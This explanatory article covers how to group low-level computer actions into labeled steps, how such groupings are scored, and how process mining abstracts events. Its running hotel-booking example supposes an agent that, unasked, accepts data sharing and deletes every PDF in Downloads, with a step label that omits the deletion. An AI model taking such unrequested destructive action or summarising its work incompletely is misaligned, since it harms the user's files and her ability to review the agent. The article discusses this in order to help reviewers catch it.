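# Grouping low-level computer actions into meaningful steps

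## What does it mean to group computer actions into steps?

Grouping computer actions into steps means dividing a detailed log of computer activity into a few named units, each with one purpose. A log is a time-ordered list of events that software writes while a person or a program works. An event is one low-level action, such as a click, a keystroke, a shell command, or an API call (a request from one program to another). A step is a group of events that someone presents as serving a single purpose. A boundary is the point in the log where one step ends and the next begins, and a label describes what a step was for or what it did.

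Raw logs are hard to use. In *Extracting Usability Information from User Interface Events*, Hilbert and Redmiles observed that window-based software produces events as a by-product of normal operation, in such volume and detail that investigators generally need automated help to reach a useful level of abstraction. Logs now also come from AI agents, programs that use a language model to operate software for a user. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired 48 people and ran several agents on the same 16 work tasks. The average recording of a person had about 5,800 actions, which fell to 981 after the researchers merged runs of key presses and scrolls and joined rapid pairs of clicks. The agents' recordings averaged only 34 actions, partly because an agent can enter an entire file in one key-press action, while a person types a phrase at a time. So the amount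 of work a single event covers varies a good deal even before any grouping.

### A hotel booking in fourteen events

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a refundable hotel room in Leeds and file the confirmation. The agent's log has fourteen events, and the right-hand column gives a reference grouping for comparison with other groupings.

| Event | Action | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open hotel site | Search |
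| 2 | Type "Leeds" | Search |
| 3 | Set date | Search |
| 4 | Click Search | Search |
| 5 | Sort by price | Search |
| 6 | Open result 1 | Compare |
| 7 | Go back | Compare |
| 8 | Open result 2 | Compare |
| 9 | Scroll through the cancellation terms | Compare |
| 10 | Accept a data-sharing pop-up | Book |
| 11 | Click Book | Book |
| 12 | Pay | Book |
| 13 | Move the confirmation PDF to the expenses folder | File |
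| 14 | Delete every PDF in Downloads | File |

Most of these placements are easy to accept, but two need an argument. Both are defensible, and both matter later. Event 10, accepting a data-sharing pop-up, isn't part of paying for a room. It is in "book" because the agent did it just before clicking the Book button, and giving it a separate step would seem too detailed. Event 14 is in "file" because it comes right after the filing and looks like cleanup.

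### Boundaries, tasks and labels

Producing the right-hand column involves three separate problems, one of which is placing the boundaries. Fourteen events have thirteen gaps between them, and each gap either is or isn't a boundary, so there are 2^13 = 8,192 ways to cut even this short log into consecutive steps. The reference grouping has boundaries at three of the gaps, after events 5, 9 and 12.

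When a log contains more than one task, a program must also assign each event to a task. Suppose the user had also asked for last month's rail invoice, and the agent had logged in to the rail company's site between events 5 and 6 and downloaded the invoice between events 9 and 10. This mixing of tasks is called interleaving. A program could place every boundary correctly and still leave the rail task in two unconnected pieces and the hotel booking in three. If the events in a step need not be consecutive, there are many more possible groupings, and fourteen events can be sorted into groups in 190,899,322 ways.

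*Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents a log as a sequence ⟨x₁, x₂, …, x_N⟩, in which each x combines a screenshot, a low-level operation and a timestamp. It defines a task as the purpose that a subsequence of these events realises, whether or not the events are adjacent. The number of tasks, their boundaries and the assignment of events to tasks are not given in advance. In a worked example, a person builds a website for a research study, and the recording contains three tasks, each split across separate stretches. Names do not reliably link the events of a task either, since the same website appears in the example as a code repository and as a web address, and the two names have no word in common.

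The remaining problem is writing the labels. Wang and colleagues define a step as one or more actions that accomplish a distinguishable sub-goal (an intermediate result toward the goal of the whole task). They reduce the job to cutting the activity into intervals and naming the sub-goal of each. That is enough when each recording covers a single known task, as theirs did, but an ordinary working day would also require assigning events to tasks.

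A label can describe what the agent did or why it did it. "Opened two hotel pages and scrolled through the terms of one" stays close to events 6 to 9. "Compared refundable rooms" is more useful, but it is a guess. The log shows only that the agent scrolled through the cancellation terms (event 9), not what the terms were or whether they affected the choice. The agent's trajectory, meaning the log together with the screenshots or tool results the agent saw and any text it wrote between actions, might show what the terms were.

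In practice, the three problems depend on each other. It is hard to see why a boundary should fall after event 9 without some idea that comparing has ended and booking has begun, and hard to name either purpose before knowing which events belong to it. The problems are still worth separating because a grouping can get one right and another wrong.

### Why one event rarely reveals intent

A recorder may store a click only as a pair of screen coordinates. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a click at (1900.8, 29.5), which they say "carries no intent on its own". Comparing the screenshots from before and after the click shows that it brought a coding application to the front of the screen, but not why the person wanted the application. If the log contains the reason at all, it is in the surrounding events.

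The booking log omits coordinates, but an event in it can still have several possible purposes. In event 7, the agent goes back. It may have rejected the first hotel, opened the page by mistake, or wanted to sort the list again. In event 8, it opens the second result, which makes re-sorting unlikely but fits the other two explanations equally well. Quite different events can also serve the same purpose. Wang and colleagues found that agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including design work that people did by eye in graphical software, so a person's log and an agent's log of the same job may have almost no events in common.

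### Nested purposes

Even an event with a clear purpose usually has more than one. The agent typed "Leeds" in event 2 to fill in a form, filled in the form to get a list of hotels, and wanted the list so it could book a room.

Several groupings of one log can therefore be right at once. They differ in granularity, the amount of activity that one step covers. A coarse version of the booking has two steps, arranging the room (1–12) and dealing with the files (13–14). A finer one would split "compare" into looking at the first hotel (6–7) and looking at the second (8–9). Both are compatible with the reference grouping because every boundary in a coarser version is also a boundary in the finer ones. A grouping that put events 9 to 11 together would conflict with the reference grouping because it crosses the boundary between "compare" and "book".

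Iqbal and Bailey (2007) used three levels of granularity to study recordings of people editing documents, manipulating images and programming. In document editing, a fine break might be moving to another paragraph, a medium one switching to another document, and a coarse one switching to an activity other than editing. Observers watched the recordings, marked the breaks they perceived, and noted the level of each and their reasons. The method came from psychology, where researchers had for decades been asking people to divide up filmed behaviour.

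### How people divide up what they watch

Much of that research rests on a technique that the psychologist Darren Newtson introduced in 1973. Viewers watch a film of someone doing something and press a button whenever they judge that one meaningful action has ended and a different one has begun. *Task and Observer Skill Factors in Accuracy of Assessment of Performance* (Newtson, 1977) recounts the early results and adds new experiments. In one of them, Newtson's instructions described a man who turns, walks over, pushes a door closed, turns and walks back. A viewer could count five actions or just one, closing the door, and the experimenter told viewers that neither was wrong.

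Viewers change how finely they divide actions, both when asked to and unprompted. In the first of the 1973 experiments, some viewers were asked to mark the smallest actions that seemed natural to them and others the largest. Those who marked small actions formed more differentiated judgements of the person on film and were more confident in them. In the second, viewers watched someone assemble a model of a molecule, and those whose tape included thirty seconds of unexpected behaviour marked finer units afterwards. In a later experiment, viewers who stood to win two dollars if a man finished a toy tower in time marked coarser units, averaging about 12 against about 21 for viewers with nothing to win. Newtson suspected that excitement was the cause, but when he tested this with bursts of noise, the drop in units was only marginally significant.

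People nonetheless agree a good deal about where the breaks fall. *The shape of action* (Hard, Recchia and Tversky, 2011) describes viewers as remarkably consistent, both with one another and with themselves when they see a film again. When viewers differ, it is often because they divide the action at different levels of detail. In a 1963 study that Newtson discusses, Dickman gave people cards describing the tiny actions in a film and asked them to sort the cards into "happenings". They agreed closely at some points and varied widely at others, and the variation turned out to come from people working at different levels of the same hierarchy of goals and subgoals. Likewise, if one person divides the booking log into four steps and another into seven, they may still agree about what the agent was doing, which makes it harder to score a grouping.

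Zacks and Tversky (2001), in *Event structure in perception and conception*, gave this hierarchy a theoretical basis. They argued that events, like objects, belong to categories and have parts. Psychologists use "event" for a unit such as pouring a cup of coffee, which is closer to a step than to a click. Kurby and Zacks (2008), in their review *Segmentation in the perception and memory of events*, give the example of making a sandwich, which consists of taking the ingredients out of the refrigerator and assembling them. Assembling them consists of adding meat, adding cheese and spreading mayonnaise. When the same viewers segment a film twice, once coarsely and once finely, each coarse boundary tends to fall near a fine one, as expected if large units are made up of smaller ones.

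The review also collects evidence on what produces a boundary. Viewers tend to mark one when there is a change in body movement, place, the people present, a cause, or the goal of the person acting. The proposed explanation is that people constantly predict what will come next, and sense that something new has begun when their predictions start to fail. Only some of these changes leave a trace in a log. Between events 12 and 13 the agent switches from a website to folders, which a program could easily detect. Between events 13 and 14 the agent keeps handling PDF files, so if its purpose changed, there was no outward sign of it. *Episodes, events, and models* gives the everyday example of a visit to a colleague's office, where no observable physical cue marks when the meeting begins or ends, so the observer has to infer both.

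Kurby and Zacks report that viewers use precise nouns and vague verbs when they describe coarse units, but use precise verbs and are less exact about the objects when they describe fine units. If people who write step labels do the same, a short list of coarse steps will tend to be clearer about which objects the agent acted on than about what it did to them.

### Who wants the steps

Several groupings can be right, and the choice depends on how the result will be used. A process analyst, who uses logs to work out how an organisation's work is actually done, may have hundreds of hotel bookings to compare. She needs the same activity to get the same label every time, and "book hotel" might be enough for events 1 to 12. Someone building an automation wants a routine that software can replay, so the city and date should be inputs, and the visit to the first hotel should be removed as noise.

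Researchers group actions into steps for different purposes. Wang and colleagues wanted to compare people with agents who reached the same results by different means, so they needed steps that name a sub-goal and ignore the tool. Jiang and colleagues list several uses, including auditing work, documenting it, and turning it into written skills for other agents to reuse. Each entry in the goal hierarchies their system produces names an outcome and leaves out the method. For example, "provision reviewer accounts" is preferable to "set up each account and verify its sign-in" because the shorter wording still applies when the next person uses a different method.

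A user who reviews an agent's work has nearly the opposite need. She knows what outcome she asked for, but not how the agent reached it or what else it did on the way. A label that names only the outcome leaves out that information.

Event 14 shows the problem. Suppose the last step of the booking is labeled "file the confirmation". The boundaries match the reference grouping, and the label is true of event 13. The four labels together read almost like the user's request, so a person comparing the two will find nothing wrong. But in event 14 the agent also deleted every PDF in the Downloads folder. Nobody asked for this, and the deleted files may have included a contract or a boarding pass. The confirmation is safe because the agent had already moved it, so checking that the task succeeded wouldn't reveal the deletion either.

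This would matter little to an analyst counting bookings, but for the user, event 14 may be the most important line in the log. A longer label, "file the confirmation and delete all PDFs in Downloads", would show the deletion without moving a boundary. Making event 14 its own step would also show it. But the same reasoning applies to event 10, where the agent agreed to share the user's data, and to event 12, where it spent her money. A longer log would contain many more such events, and giving each its own step would soon make the list too long to read.

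## How can one tell whether a grouping is right?

People usually judge a grouping by comparing it with a reference grouping that someone has made or checked, and counting the differences. Most of the measures come from text segmentation, which finds where a document changes topic and works on sentences instead of events. *Recent Trends in Linear Text Segmentation* (2024), a survey of that field, lists Pk, WindowDiff and F1 as the measures researchers use most, and adds that evaluation is still an open problem.

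In the hotel booking, the reference grouping has boundaries after events 5, 9 and 12. Suppose a program puts them after events 4, 9 and 12, so that sorting the results by price (event 5) becomes the first event of "compare" instead of the last event of "search". This is hardly a mistake, since sorting a list is a reasonable way to start comparing, but the measures differ in how much they penalize it.

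### Counting boundaries

Precision is the share of the program's boundaries that are also in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference boundaries that the program found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The program proposed three boundaries and two of them match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3. The end of the log doesn't count as a boundary. *Text Segmentation by Cross Segment Attention* (2020) leaves it out because every program would get it right, which would inflate the scores (here F1 would rise to 3/4).

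F1 ignores how far a misplaced boundary is from the reference boundary. A boundary after event 2 would have lowered the program's score as much as the one after event 4. A simple remedy is to accept any boundary within one event of a reference boundary, which raises the program's F1 to 1. But this is lenient in a short log. The three reference boundaries and their neighbours take up nine of the thirteen gaps, so a boundary placed at random would usually count as correct.

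### Sliding a window along the log

Pk gives partial credit for near misses in another way. It takes two events that are k places apart, checks whether the two groupings agree on whether they share a step, and repeats this along the whole log:

Pk = (1 / (N − k)) × Σ [same_ref(i, i+k) ≠ same_prog(i, i+k)], for i = 1 to N − k

N is the number of events, and the bracket is 1 when the groupings disagree about a pair and 0 when they agree. Researchers usually set k to half the average length of a reference step. Here, 14 events in 4 reference steps give 14/4/2 = 1.75, which rounds to 2. There are twelve pairs of events two apart, and the groupings disagree on two of them. Events 3 and 5 share a step only in the reference, and events 5 and 7 share one only in the program's version. Pk is therefore 2/12, or about 0.17, where 0 is a perfect score.

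Pevzner and Hearst (2002), in *A Critique and Improvement of an Evaluation Metric for Text Segmentation*, found several faults in Pk. A missed boundary between steps of average length costs k disagreements, while a superfluous one costs about half that on average. Pk also ignores how many boundaries lie between the two events, so an extra boundary close to a true one can partly or wholly escape. Their replacement, WindowDiff, compares the number of boundaries b in each window:

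WindowDiff = (1 / (N − k)) × Σ [b_ref(i, i+k) ≠ b_prog(i, i+k)], for i = 1 to N − k

For the example this is also 2/12, because no window contains more than one boundary in either grouping.

### Counting pairs of events

The adjusted Rand index compares the groups themselves. It looks at every pair of events in the log, however far apart, and corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

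ARI = (A − E) / (M − E), with E = R × C / T and M = (R + C) / 2

A is the number of pairs that share a step in both groupings, R the number that share a step in the reference, C the number that share a step in the program's version, and T the total number of pairs. Fourteen events make 91 pairs, so T = 91. The reference steps contain 5, 4, 3 and 2 events, so R = 10 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 20. The program's steps also give C = 20, and 16 pairs share a step in both groupings, so A = 16. E is (20 × 20) / 91, or about 4.4, and the index is (16 − 4.4) / (20 − 4.4), or about 0.74. The index is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a match at chance level.

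The adjusted Rand index is the only one of these measures that can handle interleaving. In the version of the log where the agent also fetches a rail invoice, with one event for logging in and one for the download, a program has to separate two tasks. If it places a boundary at every switch but never joins the pieces of the same task, it gets perfect scores on the boundary measures, with an F1 of 1 and a Pk and WindowDiff of 0, but an adjusted Rand index of only about 0.16. However, the index ignores the order of events, so it doesn't distinguish an event misplaced by one position from an event misplaced by ten.

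### Where the measures disagree

The table scores several other groupings of the booking against the same reference, with k = 2. Lower is better for Pk and WindowDiff.

| Grouping | Boundaries after | F1 | Pk | WindowDiff | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One boundary an event early | 4, 9, 12 | 0.67 | 2/12 | 2/12 | 0.74 |
| Sorting as its own step | 4, 5, 9, 12 | 0.86 | 1/12 | 2/12 | 0.86 |
| Search and compare merged | 9, 12 | 0.80 | 2/12 | 2/12 | 0.53 |
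| Book and file merged | 5, 9 | 0.80 | 2/12 | 2/12 | 0.83 |
| Deletion as its own step | 5, 9, 12, 13 | 0.86 | 0 | 1/12 | 0.97 |
| Every event its own step | all gaps | 0.38 | 6/12 | 12/12 | 0 |
| One step for everything | none | 0 | 6/12 | 6/12 | 0 |

The last two rows are useful for reading the others. *Text Segmentation based on Semantic Word Embeddings* (2015) notes that trivial strategies tend to get a Pk of around 50%, so a Pk of 0.4 is close to worthless even though it may look like a program that is right more often than not. (For WindowDiff the rule of thumb fails here, since cutting at every gap scores 12/12.)

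Merging "search" with "compare" and merging "book" with "file" get identical scores on every measure except the adjusted Rand index, which gives the first merger a much lower score because its steps are longer and contain more pairs of events. None of these measures depends on what the events did. A user reviewing the agent's work would probably consider the second merger worse, because a step called "find a room" hides little, while one that covers a payment and a mass deletion may hide a lot.

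Giving the deletion its own step is arguably the best grouping in the table for that user. Pk gives it the same score as the reference, and the other three measures count it as an error. A boundary's position also affects the score, because a boundary after event 13 falls inside one window while one in the middle of the log falls inside two. Padding the log with k extra places at each end corrects this.

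### Scoring the labels

Labels need a separate test because boundary measures depend only on where a step starts and ends. The program in the example placed the start and end of the final step correctly, so every boundary measure gives that step a perfect score, whether its label is "file the confirmation", "file the confirmation and delete all PDFs in Downloads" or "cancel the booking".

One option is to ask people. Jiang and colleagues had two annotators rate the goal hierarchies for 20 recorded sessions. They scored the description of the whole task from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about individual entries, such as whether the activities under an entry served one recognisable objective and whether a description faithfully summarised what happened. The annotators agreed on 85% of 995 yes-or-no judgments. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, subtracts what chance would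 produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It came to only 0.48. Together, the two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement, which is plausible because most answers were "yes". Gwet's AC1, a coefficient less sensitive to such lopsided answers, was 0.79. So even careful raters with a written rubric disagree fairly often about whether a label is good.

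A language model can also judge groupings, far more cheaply than people can. On the entries that people had rated, both model judges in the same study gave pass rates between those of the two annotators on all four main yes-or-no checks. This is reassuring but not a strong test, since a judge could match the annotators' average pass rate while failing quite different entries. Two model judges can also score the same method differently.

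The most useful question for any judge is whether the label and the events are consistent, which requires checking each against the other. Jiang and colleagues check that every step and detail in an entry appears in the recording. "File the confirmation" passes this check because the agent did file it. But the label omits a deletion, which a judge would find only by going through the events and asking whether someone who had read the label would expect each one. Their rubric partly covers this by asking for faithful descriptions and by rating whether the hierarchy includes all the major phases of the task, but a judge may not consider one deletion in a log of fourteen events a major phase.

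### Why coarse groupings pass more checks

Checks on individual steps also tend to favour groupings with few, large steps. Suppose a program divides the booking into "arrange the room" and "deal with the files". Both steps are coherent and both labels are true, so the pass rate is 100%. A seven-step version with one poor label gets 86%, although it is much more informative. "Deal with the files" is so vague that it is true of anything done in the folder, even the deletion.

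Jiang and colleagues compared their full system with a simpler version that builds the goals and the procedure in a single pass. According to one model judge, 99.1% of the simpler version's entries were coherent, against 85.7% for the full system, and 70.2% passed all five checks on goals, against 59.0%. But the full system produced 19.5 entries per session and the simpler version only 8.6, so the full system produced more entries that passed all five checks (11.5 per session against 6.0). The full system's failures were concentrated in the untidy parts of the work, such as repeated repairs, returning to a task after a switch, and logging in. The simpler version had absorbed those parts into broader entries, so they didn't lower its score.

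Counting valid steps creates the opposite incentive, to split everything. Checking that steps don't overlap and that each has a sensible level of detail corrects for this. A third method in the same comparison listed more than 100 steps per session, but the same judge found that fewer than one per session passed all five checks. A pass rate therefore means little without the number of steps.

### Where reference groupings come from

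All of the boundary scores depend on the reference, and there are four common ways to get one.

The first way is to script the task, so that the researcher knows what each event was for. The equivalent in text segmentation is to join unrelated documents, and as Pevzner and Hearst point out, nobody can then dispute where the boundaries are. Jiang and colleagues took recordings of people doing one assigned task each, cut each recording into two to four pieces, and shuffled the pieces from 2 to 15 tasks into a single log. Their system's grouping by task had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.974. The tasks weren't easy to tell apart just by which applications they used, since 70.4% of task pairs shared an application even after the researchers excluded browsers and system utilities.

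Still, a grouping counts as correct only if it matches the script. In a sample of 1,107 of the system's task labels, most of them correct, 68 treated part of an assigned task as a separate task. In about a third of those 68, people had switched to personal activities, so the system was arguably right to separate them, but the labels still counted as errors. Each piece also had to contain at least ten activities, so the test had no very brief interruptions, which are common in ordinary work and probably harder to detect.

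The people who did the work can also mark their own steps. They know their purposes, including those that leave no trace on the screen. But marking steps during the work interrupts it, and marking them afterwards relies on memory, and people may make the work look more orderly than it was. Relying on an AI agent to mark its own steps has a further problem, because its account of them may be what the reviewer wants to check.

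Outside annotators, whom Iqbal and Bailey used for their recordings of computer work, don't have that interest in the result. But they don't know the purpose either, so they are likely to favour visible changes, such as a new application, over invisible ones like the change between events 13 and 14. They also choose different levels of detail. Fournier and Inkpen (2012), in *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement*, argue that no single annotator's version should serve as the truth, since annotators who divide up texts often agree rather poorly. They propose measuring agreement within a group of annotators, then adding the program to the group and seeing whether agreement drops. Their measure counts the edits needed to turn one grouping into another, and treats neither as the reference. Moving a boundary by one place counts as one edit, so the program in the running example scores 12/13. The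 measure is lenient when boundaries are rare, though, and putting the whole booking in one step would still score 10/13.

The remaining approach is to decompose the goal before anyone looks at the log. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *OSWorld-Pro* for 305 tasks in which agents operate Linux desktops. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, split each goal into single-objective subgoals, and people corrected the lists, which average 9.2 subgoals. Annotators then marked which subgoal each action (a "step" in the paper) targeted, in trajectories averaging 55.1 actions. They found that 98.3% of the actions targeted exactly one subgoal.

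That percentage probably makes computer work look tidier than it is. The researchers skipped tasks whose subgoals didn't depend on one another in sequence. For each action, annotators could stay on the same subgoal, move to the next one, or choose "None" if the action served no subgoal. They couldn't record that an agent had returned to an earlier subgoal, so the rules excluded most interleaving.

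The same rules help explain the very high agreement. Annotators and reviewers who worked independently reached a kappa of 0.987 on which subgoal an action targeted, 0.940 on whether the action completed the subgoal, 0.869 on whether it made progress, and 0.847 on whether the subgoal was feasible. The kappa of 0.987 shows that people can reliably sort actions into an ordered list of subgoals they already have. It doesn't measure whether two people with only the recording would divide it in the same places or come up with the same list. Similarly, on a version of F1 averaged over the possible answers, the best model judge nearly matched people on the target (97.0 against 98.4) but was far behind on progress (74.7 against 94.1).

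A list of subgoals written from the goal also contains only what the user asked for. In the hotel booking, no subgoal would mention emptying the Downloads folder, so an annotator following the rules should mark event 14 as "None", which would show that the user hadn't asked for it. But the guidelines assign cleanup, such as closing menus and windows, to the subgoal the agent has just completed, and an annotator might easily treat the deletion the same way. The instructions for the model judges make this mistake more likely, because they ask for at least one subgoal per action where possible.

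## How does process mining turn low-level events into activities?

Process mining studies how an organisation's work actually runs, using the logs its software keeps. These logs cover many runs of the same process, each called a case. One customer's claim for compensation, for example, is a case. Every event has a case identifier, a timestamp and the name of what happened. A process discovery algorithm takes all the cases and produces a process model, which is a diagram of the activities and the orders in which they can occur. Conformance checking compares cases with an existing model and finds those that depart from it.

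Most process mining techniques assume that people in the organisation would recognise each logged event as a piece of work. *Event abstraction in process mining*, a review by van Zelst, Mannhardt and colleagues (2020), points out that they often wouldn't. In its example, a claims clerk performs one activity, "register request", and the software records three events with names like "opsi_pp_open". Turning such events back into activities is called event abstraction.

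### Why fine-grained events produce poor models

Skipping this step often produces an unreadable model. In *From Low-Level Events to Activities*, de Leoni and Dundar (2019) ran a discovery algorithm on the log of werk.nl, a Dutch website for job seekers. The log has 335,655 events in 2,624 cases, and the resulting diagram was a dense mass of arrows.

Process discovery on low-level events also often produces a model that allows almost any sequence. Tax and Sidorova (2016), in *Event Abstraction for Process Mining using Supervised Learning Techniques*, imagine a home with sensors on the furniture, whose occupant alternates between taking medicine and eating. Taking medicine involves the medicine cabinet, the cups cabinet and the water, while eating involves the cups cabinet, the cutlery drawer and the dishwasher, in nearly any order. Because the two activities share a cabinet and can start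 and end in many ways, the discovery algorithm missed the alternation and returned a model that allowed almost every sequence of sensor events. It would have found the alternation easily if the log had contained only the events "eating" and "taking medicine".

Two measures describe these faults. Fitness is the share of the behaviour in the log that the model allows. Precision is high when the model allows little behaviour that the log doesn't contain (this is unrelated to the precision of boundaries). A flower model, in which any activity can happen at any time, has perfect fitness and very poor precision. Researchers often combine the two measures in an F-score, calculated like F1. Figures from different papers are rarely comparable, because fitness and precision can each be calculated in several ways. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (Tax, 2019) discusses three measures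 of fitness and six of precision.

### Defining event abstraction

Formally, an abstraction technique α takes a sequence of fine events σ and returns a sequence of coarser ones:

α(σ) = σ′, usually with |σ′| much smaller than |σ|

The coarser events stand for activity instances. An activity class is a kind of work, such as paying for a hotel, and an activity instance is one occasion of it, such as the payment in event 12 of the booking log. A technique can recognise the right class and still miscount the instances, for example by counting two payments in a row as one.

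Van Zelst and colleagues classify techniques along seven dimensions. The last column applies each one to the hotel booking.

| Dimension | Alternatives | In the hotel booking |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Extra input, such as labelled cases or a process model, or the log alone | Whether someone supplies the list "search, compare, book, file" |
| Interleaving | Activities can overlap, or each covers an unbroken run of events | Whether the rail login and download can form one activity with "compare" between them |
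| Outcome | One sequence of activities, or probabilities over several | Event 14 as "file", or as 70% "file" and 30% "clean up" |
| Data | Separate events, or continuous sensor readings | Separate events |
| Other perspectives | The order of events only, or also times, people and other attributes | Whether the technique uses the folder name in event 13 |
| Event class to activity class | A kind of event belongs to one kind of activity, or to several | Whether scrolling can occur in both "search" and "compare" |
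| Event instance to activity instance | A single event belongs to one activity, or to several | Whether event 5, sorting by price, can be in "search" and "compare" at once |

Of the 21 approaches in the review, 14 are supervised. More than half use only the order of events in the log. Most of the recent approaches allow one type of event to belong to several types of activity, but almost none allow a single event to belong to more than one activity. If an agent logs in once and then does two tasks on the same site, nearly all of them would assign the login to only one task.

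### Learning labels from examples

If someone has already written the correct activity beside every event in some of the cases, a program can learn to label the rest. Tax and Sidorova use a conditional random field, a statistical model that assigns a probability to a whole sequence of labels y given a sequence of events x:

p(y | x) = (1 / Z(x)) × exp( Σₜ Σₖ λₖ fₖ(t, yₜ₋₁, yₜ, x) )

Each f is a feature of the event at position t, λ is its learned weight, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The features include the events just before this one, the person responsible, the time of day and the time since a related event. Because they also include the previous label, the same kind of event can get different labels at different points in the sequence. A cups cabinet event can be labeled "taking medicine" when it comes between the medicine cabinet and water events, and "eating" when a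 dishwasher event follows.

The program then merges neighbouring events that have the same label into one activity with a start time and an end time. In the paper's illustration, eight sensor events become three activities: taking medicine, eating, and taking medicine again.

They tested the method on sensor data from a real home, treating each day as a case and predicting each day's activities after training on all the other days. They scored each prediction by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the predicted sequence of activities into the true one, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. The average score was 0.70. On a synthetic log from a simulated photocopier it was 0.97, and the program correctly labelled all 7,570 events of the two kinds that could belong to either of two activities. They gave no fitness or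 precision figures for the resulting models. They compared the diagrams instead, and the home's daily routine became visible.

The score can miss errors in where one activity ends and the next begins. If the program put event 5 of the booking in "compare", the merged sequence would still be search, compare, book, file, and would score 1. Merging also assumes that only one activity happens at a time, and it joins repetitions, so if an agent booked two hotels in a row, the two "book" activities would become one. The largest obstacle is probably labelling the cases, since somebody has to go through them event by event.

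### Matching frequent patterns

Mannhardt and Tax (2017), in *Unsupervised Event Abstraction using Pattern Abstraction and Local Process Models*, do without labelled cases. They rely on local process models, small models that typically cover up to five kinds of event and describe a frequent fragment of the process. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Discover candidate local process models and rank them by how many events in the log they account for.
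2. Drop any candidate that covers nearly the same kinds of event as a higher-ranked one.
3. Treat each remaining model as a pattern for one activity, align the log to the patterns, and replace each matched stretch with a single coarse event.
4. Run an ordinary discovery algorithm on the shorter log.

Aligning a log with the patterns means finding the path through the patterns that has the fewest mismatches with the log. Suppose the algorithm has found a "checkout" pattern in a company's thousands of hotel booking logs: click Book, tick the terms box, pay. Here is the best alignment of events 10 to 14 of one booking with that pattern.

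| Log | Checkout pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a data-sharing pop-up | – | Unmatched event |
| Click Book | Click Book | Match |
| – | Tick the terms box | Missing event |
| Pay | Pay | Match |
| Move the confirmation PDF | – | Unmatched event |
| Delete every PDF in Downloads | – | Unmatched event |

If each gap on either side adds a penalty of 1, this alignment has a total penalty of 4. Without the pattern, all five events would be unmatched, for a penalty of 5, so the algorithm records a checkout. Tolerating gaps is useful when logs are incomplete. But anyone who knows the pattern and reads "checkout" in the new log will wrongly assume that the agent ticked the terms box.

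The three unmatched events matter more to a user who is checking the agent. The alignment technique that Mannhardt and Tax build on keeps only events that belong to a pattern, so it would reduce these five events to "checkout" and drop both the data-sharing consent and the deletion. Mannhardt and Tax put unmatched events back because they don't assume that their patterns cover the whole process, so the result is "accept pop-up, checkout, move PDF, delete PDFs". This list is shorter than the original, and the deletion stands out more. The deletion may still be lost in the fourth step, because the discovery algorithm in their experiments used a 20% noise filter to remove infrequent behaviour from the process model.

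They tested the procedure on five real logs, including records of road fines and of hospital patients with sepsis. Before measuring fitness and precision, they expanded each activity in the new model back into its pattern to compare the model with the original events. The F-score improved on three of the five logs. On a log of closed problems from the 2013 BPI Challenge, a process-mining contest, precision rose from 0.53 to 0.86 while fitness fell from 0.84 to 0.65, and the F-score rose from 0.65 to 0.74. The new model was much less permissive, but it accounted for less of what had happened.

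These results came from trying many settings. The best number of patterns was one for the closed problems and five for the sepsis log, and the authors had no rule for choosing it in advance. A user with a new log would have to experiment, and might do worse.

### Splitting at pauses

People often work in bursts, and the pauses between bursts can serve as boundaries. De Leoni and Dundar start a new session whenever the gap between two events reaches a threshold set by the analyst. In their example, events a, b, c, a and d occur at times 1, 3, 4, 10 and 13. With a threshold of 5, the gap of 6 between c and the second a splits them into two sessions.

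The program then converts each session into a list of numbers. These can be counts of each kind of event, so that the sessions above become (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), in the order a, b, c, d. They can also be the average time spent on each kind. A clustering algorithm groups similar sessions, and each cluster becomes an activity. A heat map shows which kinds of event dominate each cluster, to help the analyst name it. Finally, the program replaces every session with a start event and an end event named after its cluster.

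For werk.nl, the authors set the threshold to 15 minutes, which is when the site logs visitors out. They compared two clustering algorithms: k-means, which needs the number of clusters in advance, and DBSCAN, which finds dense groups and leaves out unusual sessions. Their second log, from a Dutch municipality's handling of building permits, had 44,354 events of 304 kinds in 832 cases. For this log they used a threshold of eight hours. The table lists their results alongside those for the closed problems.

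| Log | Abstraction | Fitness | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed problems | None | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Closed problems | Local process models | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| werk.nl | Sessions, k-means | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| werk.nl | Sessions, DBSCAN, unusual sessions removed | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| werk.nl | Sessions, DBSCAN, unusual sessions reassigned | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Building permits | Sessions, DBSCAN, unusual sessions reassigned | 0.79 | Software never finished |

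De Leoni and Dundar give no figures without abstraction for werk.nl or the building permits, so the table can't show how much the sessions helped. They also measured fitness and precision against the abstracted log, while Mannhardt and Tax measured them against the original events. This matters because abstraction can make a log easier to model by discarding information. For example, if every case became a single event called "activity", a model with one step would fit the log perfectly.

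The practical evidence is more encouraging. A representative of the agency that runs werk.nl called the new model the most understandable analysis of the site's use that they had seen. In the building-permit log, the shorter sequences also made it possible to compare employees. One coarse activity, entering the date a confirmation went out, occurred in 67% of one employee's cases and 13.7% of the other employees' cases.

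Unusual sessions are a weak point. Removing them cut fitness to 0.28 on werk.nl, so the method instead puts each one in the nearest cluster, where it gets the same name as more ordinary sessions. The threshold for splitting sessions at pauses can also cause errors. An agent might complete the hotel booking in three minutes without a pause, which would make all fourteen events one session. If the clusters were based on time spent and a slow hotel page had taken up most of that time, the program might name the whole booking "open a search result".

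### Applying rules about the process

Experts can also state what they know directly, for example in an ontology, a structured vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them. In an approach by Leonardi and colleagues, reviewed by van Zelst and colleagues, the program maps events to the most basic terms in the ontology and applies rules to derive broader concepts. For the booking, the rules might classify clicking Book and paying as parts of a purchase, and buying a room as part of arranging travel. The activities come with labels because the expert has already named the concepts. The events in an activity don't have to be adjacent.

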